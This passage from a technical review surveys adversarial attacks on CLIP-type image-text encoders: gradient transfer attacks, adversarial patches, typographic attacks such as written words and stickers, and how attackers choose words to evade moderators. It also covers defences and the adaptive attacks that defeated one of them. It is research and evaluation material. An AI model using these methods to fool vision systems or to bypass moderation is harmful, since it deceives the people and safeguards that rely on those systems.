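Yu and colleagues deal with overfitting in the image attack. They made perturbations on pictures with no clear content, such as random noise, then added them to real photographs. The perturbations still worked on the surrogate, the CLIP model used to make them, but transferred much less well to ALBEF and TCL than to another CLIP model. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of any attack's gradient, which they call surrogate-specific bias, exploits the surrogate regardless of what the picture shows.

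Their DeBias-Attack estimates the bias and subtracts it. It develops one perturbation on the real photograph and another on the average of all images in the dataset, with fresh noise at each step. It then adds each perturbation to the photograph and computes the gradients g and r. The corrected direction is

d = g − 0.9 · c · r, with c = max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖².

For example, if g = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then c = 3 and d = (0.3, 4). The correction removes 90% of the part of g that points along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The attack's final output uses a third perturbation, which is updated using the sum of its own gradient and d. After each step, the attack also checks whether to change the replacement for one word of the caption.

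With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the correction raised text-retrieval success on CLIP ViT-B/16 from 56.9% to 70.1%, and image-retrieval success from 65.9% to 73.3%. The benefit depends heavily on the factor of 0.9. Text-retrieval success was 66.5% with a factor of 0.8 and 63.9% with 1.0. An attacker without access to the target could not tune the factor on it, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

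The evidence for closely related models is inconsistent. The main results give 97.7% for text retrieval from ALBEF to TCL, but the tests of individual components give 91.9% for what appears to be the same setting. Those tests give 93.3% without the correction, so whether it helps or hurts on this pair depends on whether 97.7% or 91.9% is right.

Ren and colleagues also tested some attacks at 8/255, which allows a rough comparison:

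| ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, 8/255 | Source | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | Ren and colleagues | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| SGA | Yu and colleagues | 37.1% | 47.0% |
| SA-AET | Ren and colleagues | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| SA-AET | Yu and colleagues | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| SimVLA | Ren and colleagues | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| DeBias-Attack | Yu and colleagues | 70.1% | 73.3% |

DeBias-Attack leads SimVLA by seven and three points, but the two groups' results for SGA differ by about as much or more, so it's unclear which of the two newer attacks is stronger. Both studies support Lu and colleagues' explanation that earlier attacks fit the surrogate too closely, and both improve on SGA's approach of using more captions and image sizes. They differ on the text attack. DeBias-Attack repeats it after every step and still transfers well, so repetition alone can't explain poor transfer.

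Yu and colleagues also used their examples to attack image captioning. The altered pictures lowered a captioning model's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 56.3, while SGA lowered it only to 91.2. Their figures for chatbots, such as a success rate of 67.5% on GPT-4o, are harder to interpret, because they count an attack as a success when the CLIP similarity between picture and caption falls below the average for unaltered pictures. If that average is taken over all unaltered pictures, roughly half of the captions for those pictures would also count as successes.

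### A robust text encoder

Defences for CLIP have mostly concerned the image encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text encoder to withstand changed characters, using the same idea as FARE, its counterpart for images. With f for the original text encoder, f_θ for the one in training and S′ for a version of the sentence S with at most k changed characters, they

minimise over θ the average over S of [ the maximum of ‖f(S) − f_θ(S′)‖² over all permitted S′ ].

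The new encoder learns to give a misspelt sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the correctly spelt version. Training needs no labels or images, and the new encoder can replace the original in an existing system.

The difficulty is finding a bad misspelling quickly enough to use in training. A sentence of 50 characters has 101 places for an edit: the characters themselves, the gaps between them and the two ends. With an alphabet of 96 characters, that makes nearly 10,000 possible edits. Charmer, an existing attack, tests every place and then tries the whole alphabet in the most promising ones, which takes about 2,000 trials if it keeps 20 places. The new method, LEAF, always takes 100:

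1. Pick 50 places at random, put a space in each, and keep the place with the highest loss.
2. Try 50 random characters there and keep the one with the highest loss.

On the small ViT-B/32, attacking a batch of 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with LEAF and 118 seconds with the 20-place version of Charmer. After one pass through the training data, the resulting encoders were almost equally robust, at 59.8% and 60.2%. Full training makes 30 passes through 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches, so the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and nearly 26 days with Charmer. Larger encoders take longer. A single A100 graphics card was enough for all the text encoders, while the robust image encoders required eight.

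Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested CLIP's text encoder on AG-News, a set of news items in four categories. They chose one picture for each category and assigned each item to the picture with the closest embedding, the reverse of zero-shot image classification. The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14 under attacks of size 2/255 on images and one character on text.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
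|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| robust | original | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| original | robust | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| robust | robust | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each robust encoder protects only against attacks on its own type of input. Adding the robust text encoder to the robust image encoder raises accuracy on attacked text by almost 19 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by about two. Training on random misspellings, without searching for the most damaging ones, gives about ten of those 19 points.

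Without the ban on new English words during training, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%. An encoder trained to give "beer" the same embedding as "bear" loses a distinction needed to label pictures.

The robust encoders also did better at finding COCO pictures when an attack changed one or two characters of the query to bring it closer to an unrelated text.

| Model | Encoders | R@1, clean | R@1, one character | R@1, two characters |
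|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | robust | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | original | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | robust | 56.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

When two characters are changed, the original ViT-L/14 loses 38% of its recall and the robust version loses 17%. Making the model robust lowers clean recall more for ViT-g/14, which loses almost five points.

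These results don't cover the attacks on retrieval described above. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that replace words, and they trained the two encoders separately. They acknowledge that an attack optimised on image and text together, such as Co-Attack, might still succeed.

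## Written words in the image as an attack

The attacks described so far alter image files and captions, where the attacker controls every value exactly. Someone who can only place things in front of a camera has much less control, because the angle, distance and light all change the pixels. In 2017, researchers overcame this on ordinary image classifiers by optimising an example for many views at once, or by dropping the requirement that it be hard to see. In 2021, CLIP made a far simpler attack possible, in which the attacker writes the wrong answer on a piece of paper and puts it in the picture.

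### Attacks that work through a camera

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for one example that keeps working under random changes such as rotation, rescaling, different brightness and noise. With T for the collection of such changes and y* for the target label, they solved

maximise over z the average over t in T of [ log P(y* | t(z)) − λ · d(t(z), t(x)) ].

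P is the probability that the classifier gives to the target, d measures the visible colour difference between the altered and the original picture after the change t, and λ sets the weight of that difference. This method is called Expectation over Transformation, the averaging technique later used to break randomised defences.

The logarithm steers the attack towards examples that work from every angle. Suppose one example gives the target a probability of 0.99 in nine views out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability (0.89 against 0.6), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.51 against −0.70), so the attack selects the second.

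For solid objects, the attack changes the colours on the surface and treats the rendering of the object as part of t. In any fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The attack used random targets against Inception v3.

| Test | Views of each example | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
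| 200 solid objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The printed results come from only two objects, and the simulated results varied widely (a standard deviation of 21.7 points), so another object could do much better or worse. Anyone repeating the experiment should also be careful with λ. Athalye and colleagues write that they kept the smallest of four values that still gave the target label in over 90% of test views, but they probably meant the largest, because a smaller λ permits a more visible change.

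Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. Their attack replaces part of the picture with a patch p. With A(p, x, l, t) for image x after the patch, transformed by t, goes in at location l, they solved

maximise over p the average over x, l and t of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)).

The average is also taken over images, so the patch, like a universal perturbation, works in scenes the attacker has never seen, but it changes only one area of the image. In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 assigned a 97% probability to "banana" for a photograph of a banana on a table. With a printed patch next to the banana, it assigned a 99% probability to "toaster".

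Brown and colleagues also tested patches of different sizes, pasting each size at random places in 400 ImageNet photographs. The patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. They worked on another company's image-recognition app only when they filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues attribute the attack's success to how classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to label the photograph by whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

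### An apple labelled "iPod"

On 4 March 2021, two months after CLIP's release, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. Its most famous picture shows a Granny Smith apple with "iPod" written on a paper label. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to the caption quoted in HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021). Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested the attack after noticing that the model was learning to read.

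Goh and colleagues attribute these attacks to neurons that respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or in writing. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. Another, the finance neuron (number 1330 in an enlarged version of CLIP's ResNet-50), responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". A simple classifier built on these neurons calculates the score for "piggy bank" as a weighted sum of their activations. If the finance neuron has a weight of 2 and a few dollar signs raise its activation by 3, the score rises by 6, whatever else the picture shows. Goh and colleagues used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

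CLIP's training rewards reading text in images. About half of the images in LAION-2B, a large public training set, contain text, according to a study cited in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025). If a caption repeats the words on a shop sign, reading the sign is an easy way to match the image to its caption. Image generators guided by CLIP use the same shortcut. In examples from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), a generator prompted with "peas" or "corn" often drew the word itself, since this raises the image's match with the prompt.

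OpenAI reported in its summary of the research that photographs of handwritten words can often fool CLIP, but gave no success rates. Goh and colleagues tested the attack more systematically by writing the same word at eight fixed positions on many images, and found that its success depended on the word.

*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021), an early follow-up, consists of single examples. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as "bee", the nearest word on the list of classes. Misspelling the word sometimes made the attack fail. When "bike" was written in small letters on a Ford Model T, the top label didn't change, but when "mountain bike" was written in larger letters, it became the top label. Noever and Noever attribute this to text size, but they also changed the wording, and only "mountain bike" was on the list. Larger experiments have since confirmed that text size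 matters.

### Fort's stickers

In a March 2021 blog post, *Pixels still beat text*, Fort asked whether small pixel changes could override a written word. He wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand and pasted them onto the test pictures as stickers. A wrong name typically changed CLIP's label to that name. The correct name raised accuracy on the 10,000 images from 87.37% to 100%. This result reflects CLIP's ability to read more than its ability to recognise objects, because every picture had the answer written on it and CLIP only had to tell ten words apart.

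Fort reports that pixel attacks of the kind he had tried in January still changed the label to any other class very easily, though one might expect such easy pictures to be harder to attack. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results on embeddings, where a change of one colour step per value was usually enough to make a false description win.

Fort then limited where the pixels could change. In one example, a sticker had changed CLIP's label for a bird to "deer", and the attack's target was "automobile". CLIP gave "automobile" 98% when the attack could change pixels anywhere, and 96% when it could change only those outside the sticker. The attack was weaker when it had the same budget but could change only pixels inside the sticker, and in many other cases this version failed to change the label.

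Fort concludes that CLIP's reading is less brittle than the rest of its vision, but concedes that the sticker's small area could be the reason. In the linear account of adversarial examples, a sticker that covers a tenth of the picture gives the attacker a tenth of the effect of changing the whole picture. A fairer test would compare the sticker with an area of the same size that contains no writing. Fort shows individual pictures and doesn't count successes, so the post doesn't establish which explanation is right.

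Fort also moved an altered "deer" sticker to new pictures. CLIP then mostly gave the object's real label, with slightly higher probabilities for both "deer" and "automobile". The perturbation depended on the picture it was made for, whereas Brown and colleagues trained their patch on many pictures to avoid this. In a last experiment, Fort alternated between adding "truck" stickers to a picture of a cat and attacking the pixels to get "dog", and CLIP's label matched whichever he had done last.

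### Is a written word an adversarial example?

Fort writes that a sticker with writing on it "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack". OpenAI compares it to the adversarial patch, which also works in the real world, and adds that writing needs "no more technology than pen and paper". The patch had already departed from traditional attacks. Brown and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that change the output "without a visible change to a human", but they drop that condition for the patch.

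Fort is right under the definition that includes a perturbation budget. A sticker that covers 5% of a CLIP-sized image replaces about 7,500 colour values. If each changes by half its range, the L2 norm is about 43, which is 14 times the largest L2 norm possible when no value can change by more than 2/255.

The perturbation budget exists only to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, and an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" is still an apple. The harder problem is that the correct label depends on what the user wants to know. "iPod" is wrong if the user asks which object the picture shows. But CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, and a caption for this photograph could reasonably mention the word on the label. Someone searching for photographs of shop signs needs CLIP to recognize the text on them.

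The attacks a robustness figure covers depend on the definition used. Robust accuracy at 2/255 does not measure resistance to stickers. Fort's results show that performance with stickers does not measure resistance to pixel attacks either, since the correct stickers removed every ordinary error but left the pixel attack about as easy as before. A tester should therefore report robustness to stickers and to pixel attacks separately.

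Noever and Noever point out that airline logos, such as the kangaroo on a Qantas plane, can mislead a classifier even though nobody put them there to deceive it. These errors aren't adversarial examples if the term requires a deliberate change, but they can do the same damage. Defending against written words can also weaken a model's ability to read, which many users would miss, whereas nobody would miss its sensitivity to a 2/255 perturbation.

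### Measurements on real photographs

The largest test with real photographs is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people took 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers then made a second version of each picture by painting over the word in the colour of the note, and a third by adding the word back in a computer font.

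The encoder chooses between two labels, the object and the written word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so an encoder that scores below 50% picks the written word more often than the object. On average across 99 encoders, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and the computer font lowered it by 36. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these encoders.

| Encoder | Training data | Word covered | Handwritten | Computer font |
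|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.76 | 36.61 | 22.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.14 | 40.14 | 26.61 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.48 | 74.68 | 68.56 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.45 | 74.68 | 56.16 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.71 | 69.16 | 52.28 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |

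OpenAI's original models were by far the easiest to fool. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Accuracy fell further when the written notes were bigger.

Synthetic attacks are suitable for comparing CLIP-type encoders, but less so for estimating how often a real note would work. Westerhoff and colleagues' description of them as a reliable substitute for real attacks is therefore only partly true for these encoders. Among encoders that did well with the word covered, real handwriting succeeded on an average of 359 pictures and the synthetic computer font on 495, with 341 in common. The synthetic attacks thus reproduced 95% of the real successes, but their success rate was 43% instead of 31%.

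OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on its training data. It scored 88.72% when trained on the unfiltered CommonPool collection, but 71.15% when trained on only the pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave the highest cosines. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the original model's weakness. Part of the range may reflect how much the models trained, since a model that has learned less may also read less well. Training on the "large" version of the DataComp collection gave 80.10%, and training on the "extra-large" version gave 68.39%.

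Large vision-language models that use CLIP share the weakness to some degree. All the LLaVA models in the comparison contain OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder, which scores 33.85% on its own. LLaVA scored 58.43% with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 84.85% with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object that zero-shot classification doesn't use. GPT-4o scored 96.82% and Claude Sonnet 4 91.13%, but newer models have replaced both. The photographs and code are public, so anyone can repeat the test on a current encoder.

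### Choosing the word

The words in SCAM are unrelated to the objects, so the test measures the effect of an arbitrary word. An attacker can choose a more effective one. *Less is More* (2023), which trains CLIP on images without readable text, uses a harder test set, ImageNet-Atr. On the images of each class, it writes the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confuses with that class. If the model makes no such confusions, it uses the class name with the closest text embedding.

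Wang, Zhao and Larson measured how much the choice of word matters when an attacker has many pictures and doesn't want to repeat a word, because a moderator might notice the repetition. They used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, 579 one-word ImageNet labels as attack words, and only pictures the model had classified correctly. They wrote each word on its picture eight times in yellow, so the attack is hidden only in that no word appears on two pictures.

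They compared several ways of matching 579 pictures with 579 words, and repeated the comparison on five sets of pictures. Giving each picture the unused word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to its own worked best because, as in pixel attacks, the closest wrong label needs the smallest push. Giving the words with the best overall success rates to the most confidently classified pictures did barely better than random matching.

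They report that matching by similarity improved success rates by 21% over random matching. Such a figure can mean percentage points or a relative increase. From a base of 50%, the first would be a rise to 71% and the second a rise to 60.5%. Similar words also tend to cause milder errors. In one of their examples, the model labels a dragonfly a lycaenid, a kind of butterfly, though in another it labels a pizza a sidewinder, a snake.

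The same matches worked on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with similar words and from 62% to 49% with random ones. Wang, Zhao and Larson convert the 39% into an attack success rate of 61%, but the model answered 37% of the questions wrongly without an attack. It chose between only two options, so its original 63% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

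The words don't have to name the target class. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, searches for logos and unrelated text that CLIP-like models associate with a class. Some combinations succeeded on every image, and attacks transferred to other models with up to 90% effectiveness. Qraitem and colleagues also found, in contrast to SCAM, that curating the training data had little effect. The two results may be compatible, since an attack that searches for whatever works can find a new weakness when a plain word fails.

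Other attacks make the text look as if it belongs in the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, describes one called SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan wording and placement that people find natural. SceneTAP also misled vision-language models in physical tests.

### Defences that stop the encoder from reading

The most direct defence is to find and switch off the parts of the encoder that process written words in the image. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenCLIP's Vision Transformers. These networks keep one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector, the "cls token", which becomes the image embedding. Components called attention heads copy information from the patch vectors to the cls token.

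To find out where reading happens, Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the summary vector after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while the written word became recognisable abruptly in the second half of the network. They then pasted words along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head

(attention from the summary to patches with text) / (attention from the summary to all patches),

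added up over the photographs. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to patches with text and 0.10 to the others, its share for that picture is 0.75. In a grid of 14×14 patches with text in the bottom two rows, a head with no preference would have a share of about 0.14.

Dyslexify then works through the heads, starting with the highest score:

1. Switch off the head's contribution to the summary vector, and measure accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with misleading words.
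2. If accuracy on the misleading pictures has not improved, switch the head back on and go to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
3. If accuracy on the ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, undo the change and stop.
4. Otherwise leave the head off and continue.

This requires no training and involves few heads, 8 of 144 in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. In a separate experiment, Hufe and colleagues forced these heads to attend more to the summary vector and less to the patches. Written words then lost their influence, which supports the claim that these heads cause the problem.

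The table shows percent accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with misleading words in the images, and on a reading test where the encoder must pick the word in the picture from a short list.

| Encoder | Misleading words, original | Misleading words, Dyslexify | Misleading words, text blurred | Reading, original | Reading, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | 55.53 | 25.03 |
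| ViT-L | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | 65.77 | 35.50 |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | 63.50 | 51.27 |
| ViT-G | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | 65.10 | 51.40 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | 74.84 | 54.47 |

The headline gain of "22.06%" is ViT-G's improvement in percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures from the same classes changed by less than one point for every encoder. The encoders differ more in how much reading accuracy they lose than in how much protection they gain. ViT-B gains 20 points against misleading words and loses more than half of its reading accuracy, while ViT-H gains 21 points and loses about a fifth. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where text in pictures is more of a risk than a help. One such case is a model for skin lesions. Misleading words lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

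A simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each picture and blurs whatever it finds, does better in the table. It changes accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points, but it adds computation for every image, also removes legitimate text, and fails on any writing the detector misses.

Defense-Prefix learns an extra token to put in front of the class names and leaves the image encoder unchanged. On photographs of real notes, neither Defense-Prefix nor Dyslexify is clearly better. With ViT-L, Dyslexify leads by 71.0% to 62.2% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs, while Defense-Prefix leads by 82.8% to 60.6% on a set of 180. Dyslexify also leads by 4.5 points on a third set, but that set has only 110 photographs, so the difference is five photographs.

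Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks have no gradient to follow. But an attacker can adapt without a gradient by trying different words, fonts, sizes and positions against the altered model and keeping what works, much as Qraitem and colleagues search for effective logos and text. Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that someone could craft inputs that draw more attention from the reading heads.

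Dyslexify also protects only the summary vector. It does not remove information about the writing from the patch vectors, which LLaVA and similar models take as well.

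## How to test a CLIP encoder that is claimed to be robust

Almost any competent attack at 2/255 reduces the accuracy of undefended CLIP to about zero. If an encoder still labels 45% of attacked images correctly, it may be resisting the attack, or the attack may have stopped too early. The accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two. Most defences for CLIP retrain the image encoder on adversarial examples. Others leave the encoder unchanged and correct the image or its embedding during classification. The second kind has had the highest reported accuracy under attack, but lost most of it once an attack took the correction into account.

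### Two ways to retrain the encoder

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), the method Mao and colleagues published in 2022, applies Mądry and colleagues' formula to CLIP's class scores. With φ for the image encoder and sₖ(z) for the score of image z with the description of class k, the aim is to

minimise over φ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of −log( exp(s_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(z)) ) over all z within ε of x ].

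PGD approximates the inner maximum, as before, and training changes only the image encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in this loss. It uses only the descriptions of the training classes, usually the 1,000 from ImageNet, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. It also depends only on cosine similarities, which ignore the length of the embedding. Zero-shot classification ignores the length too, but large vision-language models use the embedding without normalizing it, so a change in length can cause errors in a language model trained with the original encoder.

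Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. With φ₀ for the original encoder, it aims to

minimise over φ the average over x of [ the maximum of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z within ε of x ].

The unaltered image is one of the permitted z, so the loss also keeps clean embeddings near the originals. Suppose the maximum squared distance for the dog photograph from earlier is 0.12² and its embedding has length 10. By the bound given earlier, no cosine with a text can move by more than 2 × 0.12/10 = 0.024, so the gap between "dog" and "cat" can shrink by at most 0.048. The gap was 0.05, so the label stays "dog". Training doesn't guarantee this in practice, because PGD finds a large distance but not necessarily the largest. PGD also needs a random start, as in the push-away attack, because φ equals φ₀ when training begins.

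Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with both losses on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per batch and two passes through the data. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The table gives their 2024 results, in percent, under APGD attacks with the cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses.

| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 13 other datasets: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
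|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher, and with training at 4/255 it is also more accurate under attack.

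FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scores 50.0% there without an attack and 50.2% at both budgets, about what an encoder would score if it gave every image the same label. No attack can lower that figure, because the answer hardly depends on the image. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. At 2/255 FARE still leads, by 45.5% to 41.8%. A tester who averages over datasets should leave out any on which the clean encoder scores about as well as chance.

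### Newer training methods

In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared seven methods, including their own, TRAG. They fine-tuned every encoder on ImageNet at 2/255 and tested it at 2/255 on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They used the same pair of APGD attacks, but with only 20 iterations each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

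| Method | What guides the training | ViT-B/32: clean | attacked | ViT-L/14: clean | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | class labels | 49.2 | 26.3 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| PMG-AFT | labels and the original model's class probabilities | 54.1 | 32.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 |
| FARE | the original embedding | 57.1 | 29.3 | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | the original model's attention to regions that match the text | 52.6 | 29.3 | 60.8 | 40.3 |
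| QT-AFT | the original embedding and detailed captions | 56.1 | 29.9 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| AGFT | softened probabilities from the original model | 56.4 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| TRAG | labels and a weighted match to the original embedding | 59.6 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 |

FARE led in 2024 but now trails four methods under attack with ViT-B/32 and three with ViT-L/14. TRAG leads in every column, but its lead under attack at 4/255 is small. With ViT-B/32, it scores 22.2%, compared with 21.4% for AGFT and 17.9% for FARE.

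The idea behind TRAG starts from the distance Δr between the attacked image's embedding in the new encoder and the clean image's embedding in the old one, both scaled to length 1. The penalty is

Δrᵀ M Δr,

where the matrix M sets how much movement in each direction costs. Matching embeddings, as FARE roughly does, makes every direction equally expensive. Matching class probabilities penalises movement along the line between two descriptions in proportion to the product of their probabilities. For the dog photograph, movement between "dog" and "cat" then costs about seven times as much as movement between "dog" and "fox", and movement that affects none of the listed classes costs nothing. TRAG sits between the two. It measures how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in the input for 1,000 class names, and makes the directions of the strongest responses the most expensive,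 with more weight on class names that fit the image.

TRAG beats FARE by 5.8 points under attack, but about five of those points remain when plain embedding matching replaces this matrix. Cui and colleagues ran their training set-up this way and got 58.7% accuracy on clean images and 34.4% under attack. Those five points probably come from adding labels and from the training schedule.

Including ImageNet also raises TRAG's average, because TRAG trains on ImageNet labels. Over the 15 other datasets, its lead over AGFT under attack falls from 1.5 points to 1.0. The older methods used their own published training settings, which also affect the results. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA's ViT-B/32 at 1/255 with ten PGD steps per batch instead of two, its ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 20.1% to 34.5%, but its accuracy under attack on other datasets hardly changed.

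The same comparison shows that SigLIP needs adversarial training as much as CLIP does and benefits from it. In image-text retrieval on Flickr30K, SigLIP ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of clean photographs, but for only 1.0% after ordinary PGD on the image at 2/255. After fine-tuning with TRAG on three million image-text pairs, it did so for 84.2% of clean photographs and 62.1% of attacked ones.

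All these results come from TRAG's designers. The methods' ranking is reasonable evidence that FARE is no longer the best available, but the figures are upper limits from a fairly short attack.

### Counterattacks and corrections

Retraining takes hours of computing and lowers clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues try to avoid both costs by having the user attack the image again before classifying it. Their test-time counterattack, TTC, relies on the "false stability" of attacked pictures, whose embeddings move unusually little under weak noise:

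1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
2. If it moves by 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise left in.
3. Otherwise, use PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, for two steps or more.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, with later ones weighted more heavily, and classify the result.

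With two steps and the default setting, the weights are 1.6% for the initial noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

Across 16 datasets, TTC raised ViT-B/32's accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the counterattack to five steps. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. They chose the number of steps knowing the attack's strength, which a real user wouldn't know. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but didn't know that the user would counterattack.

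ATAC, by Su and Balogh, is the defence mentioned earlier that flips and rotates the picture. It makes five altered views, a mirror image and rotations by ±15° and ±30°. With f for the embedding of the image and fᵢ for that of view i, it calculates

dᵢ = f − fᵢ, their mean d̄, and τ = the average of cos(dᵢ, d̄).

If the image is clean, the embeddings of its views shift in different directions and τ is low. If the image has been attacked, each view partly undoes the attack, because attacks are fragile, so the embeddings all shift the same way and τ is high. When τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces f with f + 7d̄ and scales the result to length 1. The formula as printed moves the embedding away from the views, but by the method's own reasoning it should move towards them. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign against working code.

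Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for TTC. Its clean accuracy was 60.2%.

These two ATAC figures can't both come from a proper test. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted change can't exceed clean accuracy. An extended version of AutoAttack with six attacks had the same problem, leaving ATAC at 60.2% on six datasets where its clean accuracy was 59.1%. Most likely, the attacks were optimised against plain CLIP, without ATAC's correction.

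### What adaptive attacks did to them

Su and Balogh investigated the anomaly and then tried to break their own defence, ATAC. Their results for ATAC are percentages averaged over six datasets. They tested the two adaptive attacks on a different set of six, where ATAC's accuracy under ordinary PGD was 76.7%.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 127.5/255 | 88.7 |
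| PGD, untargeted | 4/255 | 81.4 |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong label | 4/255 | 54.1 |
| Push-away on the embedding, no label | 4/255 | 37.5 |
| PGD, targeted | 4/255 | 35.4 |
| Adaptive, avoids the correction | 4/255 | 24.3 |
| Adaptive, triggers the correction | 4/255 | 7.2 |

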